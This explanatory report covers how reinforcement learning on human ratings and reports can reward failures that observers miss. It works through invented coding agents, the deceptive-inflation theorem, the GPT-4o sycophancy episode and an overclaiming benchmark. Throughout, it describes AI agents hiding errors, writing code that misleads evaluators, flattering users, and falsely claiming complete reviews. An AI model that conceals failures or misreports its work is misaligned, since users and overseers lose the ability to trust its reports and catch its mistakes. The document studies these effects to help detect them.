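# When reward depends on what observers notice instead of what happened

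## Outcomes, reports and the reward built on them

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and is adjusted so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In a game, the reward can be the final score. For much of what people want from a chatbot or a coding assistant, no such score exists, so developers build the reward from people's reactions, such as ratings, choices between two drafts, bug reports and clicks. People can react only to what they notice. If some kinds of failure are harder to notice than others, the reward for them is too high, and training may make them more common. Evaluation has the same problem, because a failure rate computed from complaints leaves out every failure that nobody complained about.

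### From outcome to reward

The outcome is what happened, whether or not anyone noticed it. The observation is the part of the outcome that some person sees. The report is that person's record of what they saw, and the reward is a number that the developer computes from reports. An event can go unreported because the observer never sees it, sees it but takes it for something harmless, or recognises it but has no time to write it down. The reporting probability accounts for all three possibilities, since it is the chance that someone notices and records an event of a given kind, given that it happened.

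Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can rate a response with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Suppose a user asks it to search the web and summarise what it finds. The outcome is whether the summary is faithful to the web pages. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that users rate such answers without seeing the online content the system has read. The rating therefore reflects how the summary looked to someone who had not read the sources. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on these ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A response that gets no thumbs-down may still be flawed, however. The company began withdrawing the update within days, after the model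 had become noticeably too eager to please, and named user feedback as a likely contributor.

In a comparison, a reviewer sees two attempts at the same task and picks one. Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out actions by itself, which installs graphics drivers by typing commands. Two runs both hit an error. The log of one run shows the error message, but in the other the agent has redirected error messages to /dev/null, where the operating system discards them. A reviewer who has only the logs may well prefer the run with no visible error. That preference is the report, and the reviewer gives it honestly. It is only a relative judgment, though. Lambert (2025) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer in such data is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown.

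The third example is a passive signal, which users give without meaning to rate anything. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the copying of an answer as its standard example and models it as Y = Y\* × T. Y\* is 1 if the user liked the answer, T is 1 if the user acts on that opinion, and each is 0 otherwise. The log therefore shows a copy (Y = 1) only when the user liked the answer and acted on that opinion. How often users act depends on what they came for. Someone who asks a factual question may paste a good answer into a document, while someone who is just chatting rarely copies anything, even if they like the answers.

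Passive signals are attractive because they take no extra effort to collect and arrive quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model that the software company Cursor retrains on its users' responses and can replace with a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor judges an update partly by how often the model's edits persist in the user's code and how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up. Both measures are reports in the sense used here. An edit can persist because it is right or because nobody has found the bug in it yet.

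### Policy, reward model and RLHF

A policy is the rule a trained system follows to choose its actions in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the policy assigns a probability to each possible response. Training changes the policy. A reward "favours" a behaviour if a policy with more of that behaviour would receive more reward.

People cannot rate the huge number of responses that a system produces during training, so developers usually train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model takes a request and a response and returns a single number. The commonest way to train one, which Lambert sets out in detail, uses comparisons and assumes that the chance of a person preferring response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference between their scores r₁ and r₂:

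P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two logs have equal scores, each has a predicted chance of one half of being preferred. If one scores a point higher, its chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the recorded choices, and only those choices, as closely as possible. If reviewers regularly prefer logs with no visible error, a well-trained reward model gives such logs high scores, and those scores are correct by the training objective.

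Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these parts. Lambert divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model produce responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

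Some rewards do not need a human observer. In mathematics, a program can often compare the answer with a known solution, and developers now do a good deal of training on such verifiable rewards. Like a human observer, though, an automated check can miss failures. A suite of software tests detects only the failures its authors thought to test for.

### Agent A

This report uses a made-up case from here on. A coding agent, A, does 1,000 tasks and fails 300 of them. Of the failures, 150 are visible because the program crashes or prints an error. The other 150 are silent, as when the program runs but returns a wrong total. Reviewers notice and record a visible failure with probability 0.8 and a silent one with probability 0.2. They never report a failure that did not happen. On average, this gives the following record.

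| What happened | Tasks | Reporting probability | On record as failures | Not on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | 150 | 0.8 | 120 | 30 |
| Silent failure | 150 | 0.2 | 30 | 120 |
| Success | 700 | none to report | 0 | 700 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 150 | 850 |

The measured failure rate is 15%, but the true rate is 30%. The record also understates the share of silent failures, which make up half of A's failures but only a fifth of the recorded ones. A team that set its priorities by the record would conclude that A's main problem is crashing.

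### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians have terms for gaps like this, which go back to Rubin (1976). In *Inference and Missing Data*, he asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused data to go missing. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* describes the three resulting categories, and a few changes to agent A's case will illustrate them. Suppose for now that reviewers record their verdicts in a spreadsheet as "success" or "failure", and that a task without a verdict has an empty cell.

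Data are missing completely at random when every case has the same chance of being missing. If a disk fault erases half of 1,000 verdicts at random, about 150 of the remaining 500 are failures, and the measured failure rate is still about 30%. The missing data make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

Data are missing at random when the chance of being missing differs between groups that the analyst can see but is equal within each group. Suppose 500 of the tasks are in Python, where A fails 50, and 500 are in C++, where it fails 250. The reviewers know Python better, so they check 80% of the Python tasks and find 40 failures in 400, but check only 20% of the C++ tasks and find 50 failures in 100. The combined rate is 90 failures in 500 checks, or 18%, far below the true rate of 30%. Because the language of every task is recorded, the analyst can correct this by calculating the failure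 rate for each language, 10% and 50%, and weighting each by its half of the tasks, which gives 30%.

Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. Suppose the reviewers confirm all 700 successes but enter a verdict on a failed task only if they notice the failure, which happens with the probabilities in the table. The spreadsheet then holds 700 successes, 150 failures and 150 empty cells. The failure rate among the filled cells is 150 in 850, about 18% again. Splitting the data by language does not correct the estimate this time, because within each language failures are still more likely than successes to have an empty cell. No column in the spreadsheet shows that all the empty cells are failures. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* suggests either finding more data about why the values are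 missing or testing how much the answer changes under different assumptions.

Something similar happened in practice in the training process that Jackson and colleagues describe. The process at first discarded every example in which the model made an invalid tool call, a malformed request to read a file or run a command. The model came to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so the discarded examples were disproportionately failures. The team now keeps them and counts them as negative examples.

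### Records that list only what somebody noticed

In the last spreadsheet, you can at least see which cells are empty. Pollsters are in the same position when people with weak opinions decline to answer. The missing answers differ from the others, but the pollster knows how many there are and whose they are. With 150 empty cells, A's failure rate must be between 15%, if all of those tasks succeeded, and 30%, if all of them failed. Someone could also go back and check those 150 tasks.

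Most of the feedback on deployed AI systems is a positive-only record, such as a bug tracker, which lists noticed events and nothing else. It has no blank entries for unobserved outcomes, so "did not happen" and "nobody noticed" look the same. A's tracker holds 150 entries, and anyone who computes a failure rate from it divides 150 by 1,000. This counts the unnoticed failures among the 850 apparent successes, where they make up more than one task in six, and a reward computed from the tracker gives them the same reward as good work. From the tracker alone, the true failure rate could be anything from 15% to 100%.

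The arithmetic behind this is short. If nobody reports failures that did not happen, then

recorded rate = true rate × average reporting probability.

For agent A, the reported rate is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15. An agent with half as many bad outcomes would have the same reported rate if reviewers noticed all of them (0.15 × 1), as would an agent with twice as many if reviewers noticed a quarter (0.60 × 0.25). More data of the same kind will make the estimate of 0.15 more precise, but separating the two factors requires information from outside the record about one of them.

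City governments face this problem on a large scale. New York's 311 line, which residents use to report problems such as blocked drains and fallen trees, received more than three million requests in 2021. In *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, Agostini, Pierson and colleagues (2023) studied 311 reports of street flooding after Hurricane Ida. In roughly the first four hours, residents reported floods in 177 of the city's 2,221 census tracts. Each of the other 2,044 tracts was either dry or had a flood that nobody reported, and the researchers state that these cases cannot be told apart without further assumptions. They therefore assume that floods cluster, so a tract with no reports is probably flooded if the tracts around it are.

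The direction of the error depends on what the record lists. If it lists failures, as a bug tracker does, unreported failures count as successes and the system looks better than it is. If it lists signs of approval, a response that receives none tends to be counted as bad. Wang and colleagues warn that if a developer treats every uncopied answer as a bad one, many good answers will enter training as bad examples. They add that the harm will be uneven, because users copy answers to some kinds of request more often than others. A friendly conversation would score worse than a factual answer even if it were just as good.

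Storm records are a useful comparison because they also come from whoever happened to be present. The sources for NOAA's *Storm Events Database*, the official American record, include emergency managers, police, volunteer storm spotters, newspaper clippings, insurers and the general public, and some of the information is unverified. A tornado over empty farmland may never be recorded. *Population influences on tornado reports in the United States* (Anderson, Wikle and colleagues, 2007) attributes the missing reports to sparse population and obstructed views. *Bayesian Modeling of Central U.S. Tornado Reporting Rates* (Potvin, Broyles and colleagues, 2020) notes that meteorologists still use tornado reports both to develop prediction tools and to verify them. For example, Flora, Varga and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance*, trained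 models to predict tornadoes, damaging wind and large hail a few hours ahead. They counted a place as having severe weather only if a report came from within 36 kilometres of it. They trained the models on 75 days of data and graded the forecasts on another 33, so a correct forecast of a storm that nobody reported would count as a false alarm. The study lists this reliance on reports among its limitations. Bug trackers have the same weakness, but meteorologists have worked on it for longer and have built statistical models to estimate how many tornadoes went unreported.

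## How training on reports rewards failures that nobody notices

### Agent B

Suppose a second agent, B, does the same 1,000 tasks as agent A and fails 350 of them, all silently. Reviewers notice each silent failure with probability 0.2, so they report 70 of them on average.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | 150 | 0 |
| Silent failures | 150 | 350 |
| True failure rate | 30% | 35% |
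| Failures on record | 150 | 70 |
| Recorded failure rate | 15% | 7% |

B does worse work than A, yet its recorded failure rate is less than half of A's. A developer who chose between them by counting reports would pick B.

The record ranks the agents in the wrong order because reviewers notice a crash four times as often as a wrong total. If they noticed every failure with probability 0.2, they would report 60 of A's and 70 of B's, and the record would understate both failure rates but rank the agents correctly. With the actual detection rates, more data of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. An agent whose failures were all silent could fail 750 of 1,000 tasks before its record looked as bad as A's.

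### From A towards B

Training can also gradually turn A into B. Suppose the reward for a task is 1 if nobody reports a failure and 0 if somebody does. If observers report 20% of silent failures, 80% of visible failures and no successes, the average reward is 0.8 for a silent failure, 0.2 for a visible failure and 1 for a success.

During training, A attempts each task several times, and the training program raises the probability of whatever A did in the attempts that scored well. Suppose a task is too hard for A. In most attempts, the code crashes. In a few, A happens to wrap the code in an error handler that catches any error and returns zero. All of these attempts fail, but over many such tasks the crashes score 0.2 on average and the zeros score 0.8. Each update therefore makes A a little more likely to add the error handler, until its code hardly ever crashes.

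A habit like this can spread to tasks that A could have done, because a policy is a general rule, not a separate decision for each task. Suppose that on 50 tasks A used to see an error message in time to fix its mistake, and the handler now suppresses that message. Those 50 successes become silent failures and lose 0.2 each, or 10 in total, while the 150 former crashes gain 0.6 each, or 90 in total. These changes turn A into B, for a net gain of 80, which is the difference between 150 reports and 70.

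The agent never needs to know what reviewers can see, or to want to mislead them. Filan discusses this in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* with Emmons, one of the researchers behind *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Emmons says the team deliberately chose a trial-and-error definition of deception, which makes no claim about the agent's internal reasoning. They discuss an example in which a person, for some odd reason, takes an open refrigerator door as a sign that a robot has cleaned the whole house. The robot might open the door innocently, but if people then gave it better ratings, training would lead it to open refrigerator doors.

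The drift from A to B has two preconditions. The policy must already produce silent failures sometimes, or training has none to reinforce. Hiding a failure must also be easier than avoiding it, because a success still earns the most reward. Turning a crash into a success gains 0.8. Turning it into a silent failure gains 0.6, three quarters as much, and often takes much less skill. Turning a silent failure into a success gains only 0.2, so once the crashes are gone, the agent has little incentive to improve further.

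### The observed return

Lang and colleagues give a general mathematical account of this process. They call the full history of an attempt a state sequence, s, which includes everything that happened on the computer, even if it's missing from the logs. Each history has a true return, G(s), which is its total value to the person. The true return of a policy, J, is the average of G(s) over the histories the policy produces.

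The person sees only an observation of the history, O(s), such as the log. From the log they form a belief, B(s′ | O(s)), which assigns a probability to each history s′ that might have produced it. The value they assign to what they saw is the average true return of those possible histories, weighted by the belief. This is the observed return:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all histories s′

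Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and a reviewer who sees a log with no errors is 90% sure that the task succeeded. That log's observed return is 0.9, whether the task succeeded or failed silently. A policy's observed return, J_obs, is the average of G_obs(s) over the histories s that the policy produces.

Standard RLHF maximises J_obs because people choose between logs based on observed return, but the reward model is fitted as if they chose based on true return. The logs are all people have, so the odds of their choosing one over another depend on the difference in observed return. With unlimited comparisons, the choice probabilities are known exactly, and those differences can be calculated from them. This recovers G_obs up to an added constant, which does not affect which policy scores best. The reinforcement learning step then looks for the policy with the highest J_obs.

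The problem remains even without a reward model. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A person can misjudge a history in either direction. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the underestimation error as the amount by which it looks worse:

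E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

For the reviewer who is 90% sure of success, a silent failure has an overestimation error of 0.9, and a success with the same log has an underestimation error of 0.1. A policy's two errors are the averages of these errors over the histories it produces.

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and observed return are both higher. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and true return are both lower. Agent B shows deceptive inflation relative to agent A. If reviewers assume every task succeeded unless they notice a failure, A has an observed return of 0.85 per task and a true return of 0.70, so its average overestimation error is 0.15. B has an observed return of 0.93, a true return of 0.65 and an average overestimation error of 0.28.

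Emmons illustrates both behaviours with a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents, who are watching television, can see that the child is cleaning. This gives the parents accurate information, but it makes the cleaning take longer and interrupts their programme.

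Filan questions whether overjustification is so bad, since someone worried about an AI system might be glad that it makes an effort to keep them informed. Emmons replies that he would not necessarily call it a new danger. He sees a trade-off between getting the most valuable work and being able to check it, and he points out that the training process that rewards hiding bad work also rewards revealing good work. For someone designing a reward, the practical concern is that the agent decides how much effort to put into making its work visible based on what raises the rating.

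### Theorem 4.5

Theorem 4.5, the central result of *When Your AIs Deceive You*, compares two policies. The first has the highest possible true return but not the highest observed return. The second has the highest observed return, so standard RLHF would select it, but its true return is lower than the first's. Compared with the first policy, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

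The proof is short. For any single history, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) always equals G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over histories gives

average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher observed return (J_obs) and a lower true return (J) than the truly best policy, so J_obs minus J is larger for the selected policy. Because this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, the selected policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation together with the higher observed return is deceptive inflation by definition, and less underestimation together with the lower true return is overjustification.

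The theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same history always produces the same log. It also assumes that the learner has unlimited comparison data and that people choose between logs according to the formula above, with random error that shrinks as the gap between the logs grows. Lang and colleagues concede that real people do not choose this way, but they regard the assumption as optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. Agents A and B violate the first assumption, because a reviewer may notice a silent failure one time and miss the same failure another time. But their reward comes straight from the reports, so nobody has to infer it from comparisons, and the identity in the proof also holds for random observations.

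The person must also judge each log without knowing the policy that produced it. If they knew the policy and the environment completely and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J. They would know, for instance, that 35% of B's tasks fail, and would discount its clean logs accordingly. They could even grade B correctly without seeing any logs. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it explains why experience with earlier versions of an agent can mislead a reviewer. A clean log was better evidence of success before training made silent failures more common.

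People cannot always compensate by changing how they rate, for example by marking down every clean log. Lang and colleagues construct a small case in which no such strategy leads the agent to the best action. The agent has three actions, of which b and c normally look the same to the observer. Action c is the best, but it occasionally produces the result of action a, which looks different. If the observer rewards the shared appearance of b and c, the agent chooses b, which produces that appearance every time. If the observer penalises it, the agent chooses a.

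The incentive can apply to events that the policy did not cause. In another of their examples, an episode sometimes starts in a bad state, and the agent can take a route that earns a further reward but reveals the bad start. The policy with the highest observed return gives up that reward so that the observer cannot tell whether the episode started badly.

### Hidden installation errors

Lang and colleagues work through two cases of an agent that installs software from a terminal while a reviewer reads the log. The first extends the graphics-driver example. Once the drivers are installed, the agent may try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. It can log any errors or discard them by sending them to /dev/null.

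Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r, which represents how much the reviewer minds concealment. A success produces the same log whether failures are logged or hidden, so the choice between the two depends on what the log shows after a failure.

If the agent logs its failure, the reviewer sees it and correctly values the history at 1 − 5 = −4. If the agent hides it, the log shows the drivers and nothing about CUDA. The agent may simply have stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or it may have hidden a failure, which is worth −4 − r. Let h be the reviewer's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure. The log then looks worth 1 − h(5 + r). Hiding looks better than an open failure when 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, that is, when

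h < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so the reviewer has to be at least 83% sure that silence about CUDA means a hidden failure before the reward stops favouring concealment. The threshold falls if the reviewer minds concealment more, reaching one half at r = 5. The table gives the average returns when r = 1 and the installation succeeds half the time.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return | Observed return at 50% suspicion | Observed return at 90% suspicion |
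|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, hiding errors has the highest observed return, even though logging them is actually better. This is an example of deceptive inflation, and the average overestimation error is 1.5. At 90% suspicion, RLHF selects the right policy.

More suspicion is not always better, though. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten. The agent should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1, because an open attempt is worth −2.5 on average. At 90% suspicion, stopping looks like a hidden failure and has an observed return of −4.4, so RLHF selects the open attempt. This is overjustification, because the agent tries an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it is not hiding one. At suspicion below 83%, RLHF selects the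 hidden attempt instead. No level of suspicion leads it to select stopping, because a hidden attempt that fails produces the same log as stopping, and one that succeeds produces a much better log.

### Needless verbose logging

In the second case, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the installer prints a message only if it fails. With a "verbose" option, it also prints a long record if it succeeds, which the reviewer would rather not read. A successful NumPy installation is worth 5, or 5 − r with the verbose record, and a failed one is worth −1.

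A log that ends after Python can mean that NumPy installed quietly or that the agent never tried. Let t be the reviewer's trust, the probability they give to a quiet success. If p is the chance that the installation works, skipping NumPy looks worth 5t, and the verbose attempt is worth p(5 − r) − (1 − p) and looks it. Skipping therefore looks better when

t > (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the threshold is 0.3. The table leaves out the value of Python, which is the same in every row.

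| After installing Python, the agent | True return | Observed return at 90% trust | Observed return at 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs it with default logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs it with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When the reviewer is 90% confident that an ambiguous log means success, RLHF selects an agent that does nothing and gets credit for a successful installation. At 10%, it selects verbose logging, which proves success but which the reviewer penalizes. Default logging is the best policy, but RLHF does not select it at any level of trust. Default logging produces the ambiguous log when the installation works and an error message when it fails, while an agent that skips the work gets the ambiguous log every time.

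The formal definition of overjustification is broader than its name suggests. With these numbers, at 90% trust, the reviewer slightly undervalues a quiet success, so default logging has an average underestimation error of 0.25. Skipping NumPy has no underestimation error and a lower true return, so it meets the definition of overjustification as well as deceptive inflation, even though the agent has no good work to display.

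The verbose agent shows that accurate ratings don't prove a reward is good. The reviewer neither overestimates nor underestimates anything the agent does, so a developer who checked the finished agent's ratings against what had happened would find them perfectly accurate, even though training had pushed the agent away from the best policy.

Lang and colleagues checked the thresholds by simulation. They computed an artificial reviewer's choices for all 28 pairs of histories, fitted a reward to those choices, and calculated the best policy for that reward. The behaviour switched where the formula predicted in the CUDA case, and with four exceptions in the NumPy case. The simulation confirms the algebra, but it involved no language model or human reviewers. They also tested whether a learner that models the reviewer's belief does better (see "Reward models that account for what the human saw").

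A reviewer can't simply pick the right level of suspicion, because the agent's behaviour depends on it. In the interview, Filan says that a reviewer who thinks there is an 80% chance of deception will get an agent that overjustifies, while one who puts the chance at 1% will get an agent that deceives. The reviewer is right only if their belief produces an agent that matches it. Emmons says the team has not yet analysed how training might reach such a point.

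### Evidence from training

An early example comes from the research that introduced the modern form of RLHF. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. People judged it from camera footage, and it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers could discover this by looking from another angle, but a long answer or a complicated program is harder to check in a similar way.

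Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the effect on such tasks. They chose problems with known answers so they could compare evaluators' judgments with the correct answers. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

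The team trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One was fitted to human judgments of similar arguments, and the other was a general model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, the team had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The team therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

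People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF, on 250 problems per task, without knowing which model had produced them. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. In all three set-ups, people approved outputs from after RLHF more often, although the share of correct outputs barely changed.

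| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column is the closest to a reporting probability. It covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators declined to accept about 70% of these wrong programs before training and about 52% afterwards. A change in the number of failures cannot explain this drop, and neither can reduced effort, since evaluators spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

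The outputs suggest how this happened. After RLHF, wrong programs were more tangled and had fewer helper functions, so evaluators found the logic harder to follow and relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before RLHF, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was easier to read and failed the evaluator's first test. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often when arguing for a wrong answer.

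Wen and colleagues also trained models with an oracle reward, which depended only on whether the answer or program was correct. They had people evaluate the results on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, was the cause. The comparison is cleaner for programming than for question answering, where the oracle ignored the arguments that accompanied the answers. Training therefore did not reward persuasive arguments, and many evaluators said they were unsure.

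The size of these effects is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit, may account for much of the result. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a forum version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, they add that optimising for human feedback clearly does create incentives to mislead people, both in theory and in practice. The corrected run covers only one set-up, so it does not settle the others. Still, the figures in the table are not a sound estimate of what a well-built RLHF process does. They are better evidence of what can happen when a model finds the gaps in a weak reward.

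Evidence from commercial systems is more realistic but less informative about causes. Lang and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on its o1 model, which found that o1 sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something important. The theory predicts this kind of behaviour, but a model could also acquire it in other ways, so observing it does not show what reward produced it.

After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a later account, in which OpenAI says that the update's changes, including a new signal from users' ratings, "weakened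 the influence of our primary reward signal". This explanation partly fits the theory, because a user rates an answer within seconds, while the harm from encouraging a bad decision may appear weeks later and never affect any rating.

But people may notice flattery and like it, which is a simpler explanation for the same ratings. In that case, the reward reflects a preference that OpenAI did not want to serve, and showing users more of what happened would not fix the problem. OpenAI's account does not distinguish between these explanations. It is also a diagnosis after the fact rather than an experiment that removed only the ratings.

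According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's offline evaluations before the launch did not detect the problem, and testers were told to look at tone and style but not sycophancy. Some testers still felt that the model was slightly "off". The company launched it anyway because of A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given different versions. OpenAI had thus used users' immediate reactions both to train the model and to decide whether it was ready, so the tests could miss the same problems as the training.

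## Tests of whether a reward follows events or reports of them

A developer who trains and evaluates a system on people's reactions needs at least one check that does not depend on those reactions. Four tests can provide one. A team would normally start by comparing an agent's reports with its logs, which takes little effort, and end with an experiment that requires retraining several copies of the model.

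### Comparing an agent's report with its log

Coding agents usually leave a log of their tool calls. When they finish a task, they write a report for the user, who may read nothing else. The test is to check each report from a batch of finished tasks against its log. This requires a log that the agent cannot edit and claims specific enough to check, such as "I read all 100 files".

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a benchmark called OverclaimBench around that claim. In each of its five scenarios, an agent reviews a set of files and writes a brief. Three scenarios involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of a cloud configuration (100 files) and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). The other two involve text, with 240 files of mathematical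 proofs in one and 519 documents about a software team's pending work in the other. The researchers planted between one and four serious defects in each set, such as code that stores full payment-card numbers or a backup job that reports success when it fails. Every set fits within each proprietary model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so those agents did not have to skip files for lack of room.

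To measure what each agent had read, a program counted a file as touched if the agent had seen even one line that appears in no other file. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's written account with the list of untouched files. It sorted the incomplete reviews into admissions (which disclosed the gap), omissions (which left it out), and explicit overclaims (which falsely said that the agent had read everything). Smyth and colleagues call a review misleading if it contains an omission or an explicit overclaim.

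Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. That left 1,140 runs.

| Models | Runs | Incomplete reviews | Misleading, among incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight proprietary | 740 | 530 (71.6%) | 439 (82.8%) |
| Four open-weight | 400 | 244 (61.0%) | 183 (75.0%) |
| All twelve | 1,140 | 774 (67.9%) | 622 (80.4%) |

The study's headline figures, 67.9% and 80.4%, are for all twelve models. They are lower than the figures for the proprietary models alone because the open-weight models, which anyone can download, touched every file more often and disclosed their gaps more often. Differences between the two kinds of model could also reflect the tools they ran in, since the proprietary models used their makers' own tools and the open-weight models all used Anthropic's Claude Code.

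Counting only explicit false claims of a complete review would give a misleading ranking. Grok-4.6 made such a claim in 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of any model, but in another 65.9% it did not mention that the review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 made a false claim in 59.0% of its incomplete reviews but was never silent about the omission. When both false claims and silence are counted, Opus 5 was the least misleading of the twelve models.

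The planted defects show what the gaps cost.

| Agent's coverage and report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Missed files, did not mention it | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Missed files, claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Missed files, admitted it | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. The false claim did not cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and only 1.8% of the rest. Those that admitted a gap missed the most, though admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were also harder to find. In agent A's terms, the false claim turns a visible failure into a silent one. A reader who knows that a review is partial can check the remaining files,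 but one who believes it is complete has no reason to.

One of the two explanations Smyth and colleagues offer is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the measure of success without achieving what its designers wanted. Evaluators who see only a summary may rate an honest account of partial work below a claim of complete work, and training would then penalise disclosure. The researchers note that OpenAI blamed similar false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

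The other explanation is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that coincides with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. If the training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported, doing the work and claiming to have done it always earned the same reward. No evaluator would have made a mistake, but training would not have taught the model which of the two mattered. The two goals lead to different behaviour when the work becomes long and tedious, because doing it is harder but claiming to have finished it is as easy as before.

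The study did not test what caused the overclaiming. A developer with access to the reward model could start by writing two reports of the same incomplete review, one that admits the gap and one that conceals it, and scoring both. A higher score for the report that conceals the gap would support the first explanation, while the opposite result would suggest looking at the training tasks instead.

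The apparent effect of an intervention can also depend on the denominator. In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, which are extra copies of an agent that do part of the work. Requiring them reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, and misleading reviews fell from 46% to about 31% of all reviews. But the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, which on its own could suggest that delegation made the agents less honest. A team should report both figures, because users care how often a review misleads them, and the share among incomplete reviews shows how the agent behaves once it has left a gap.

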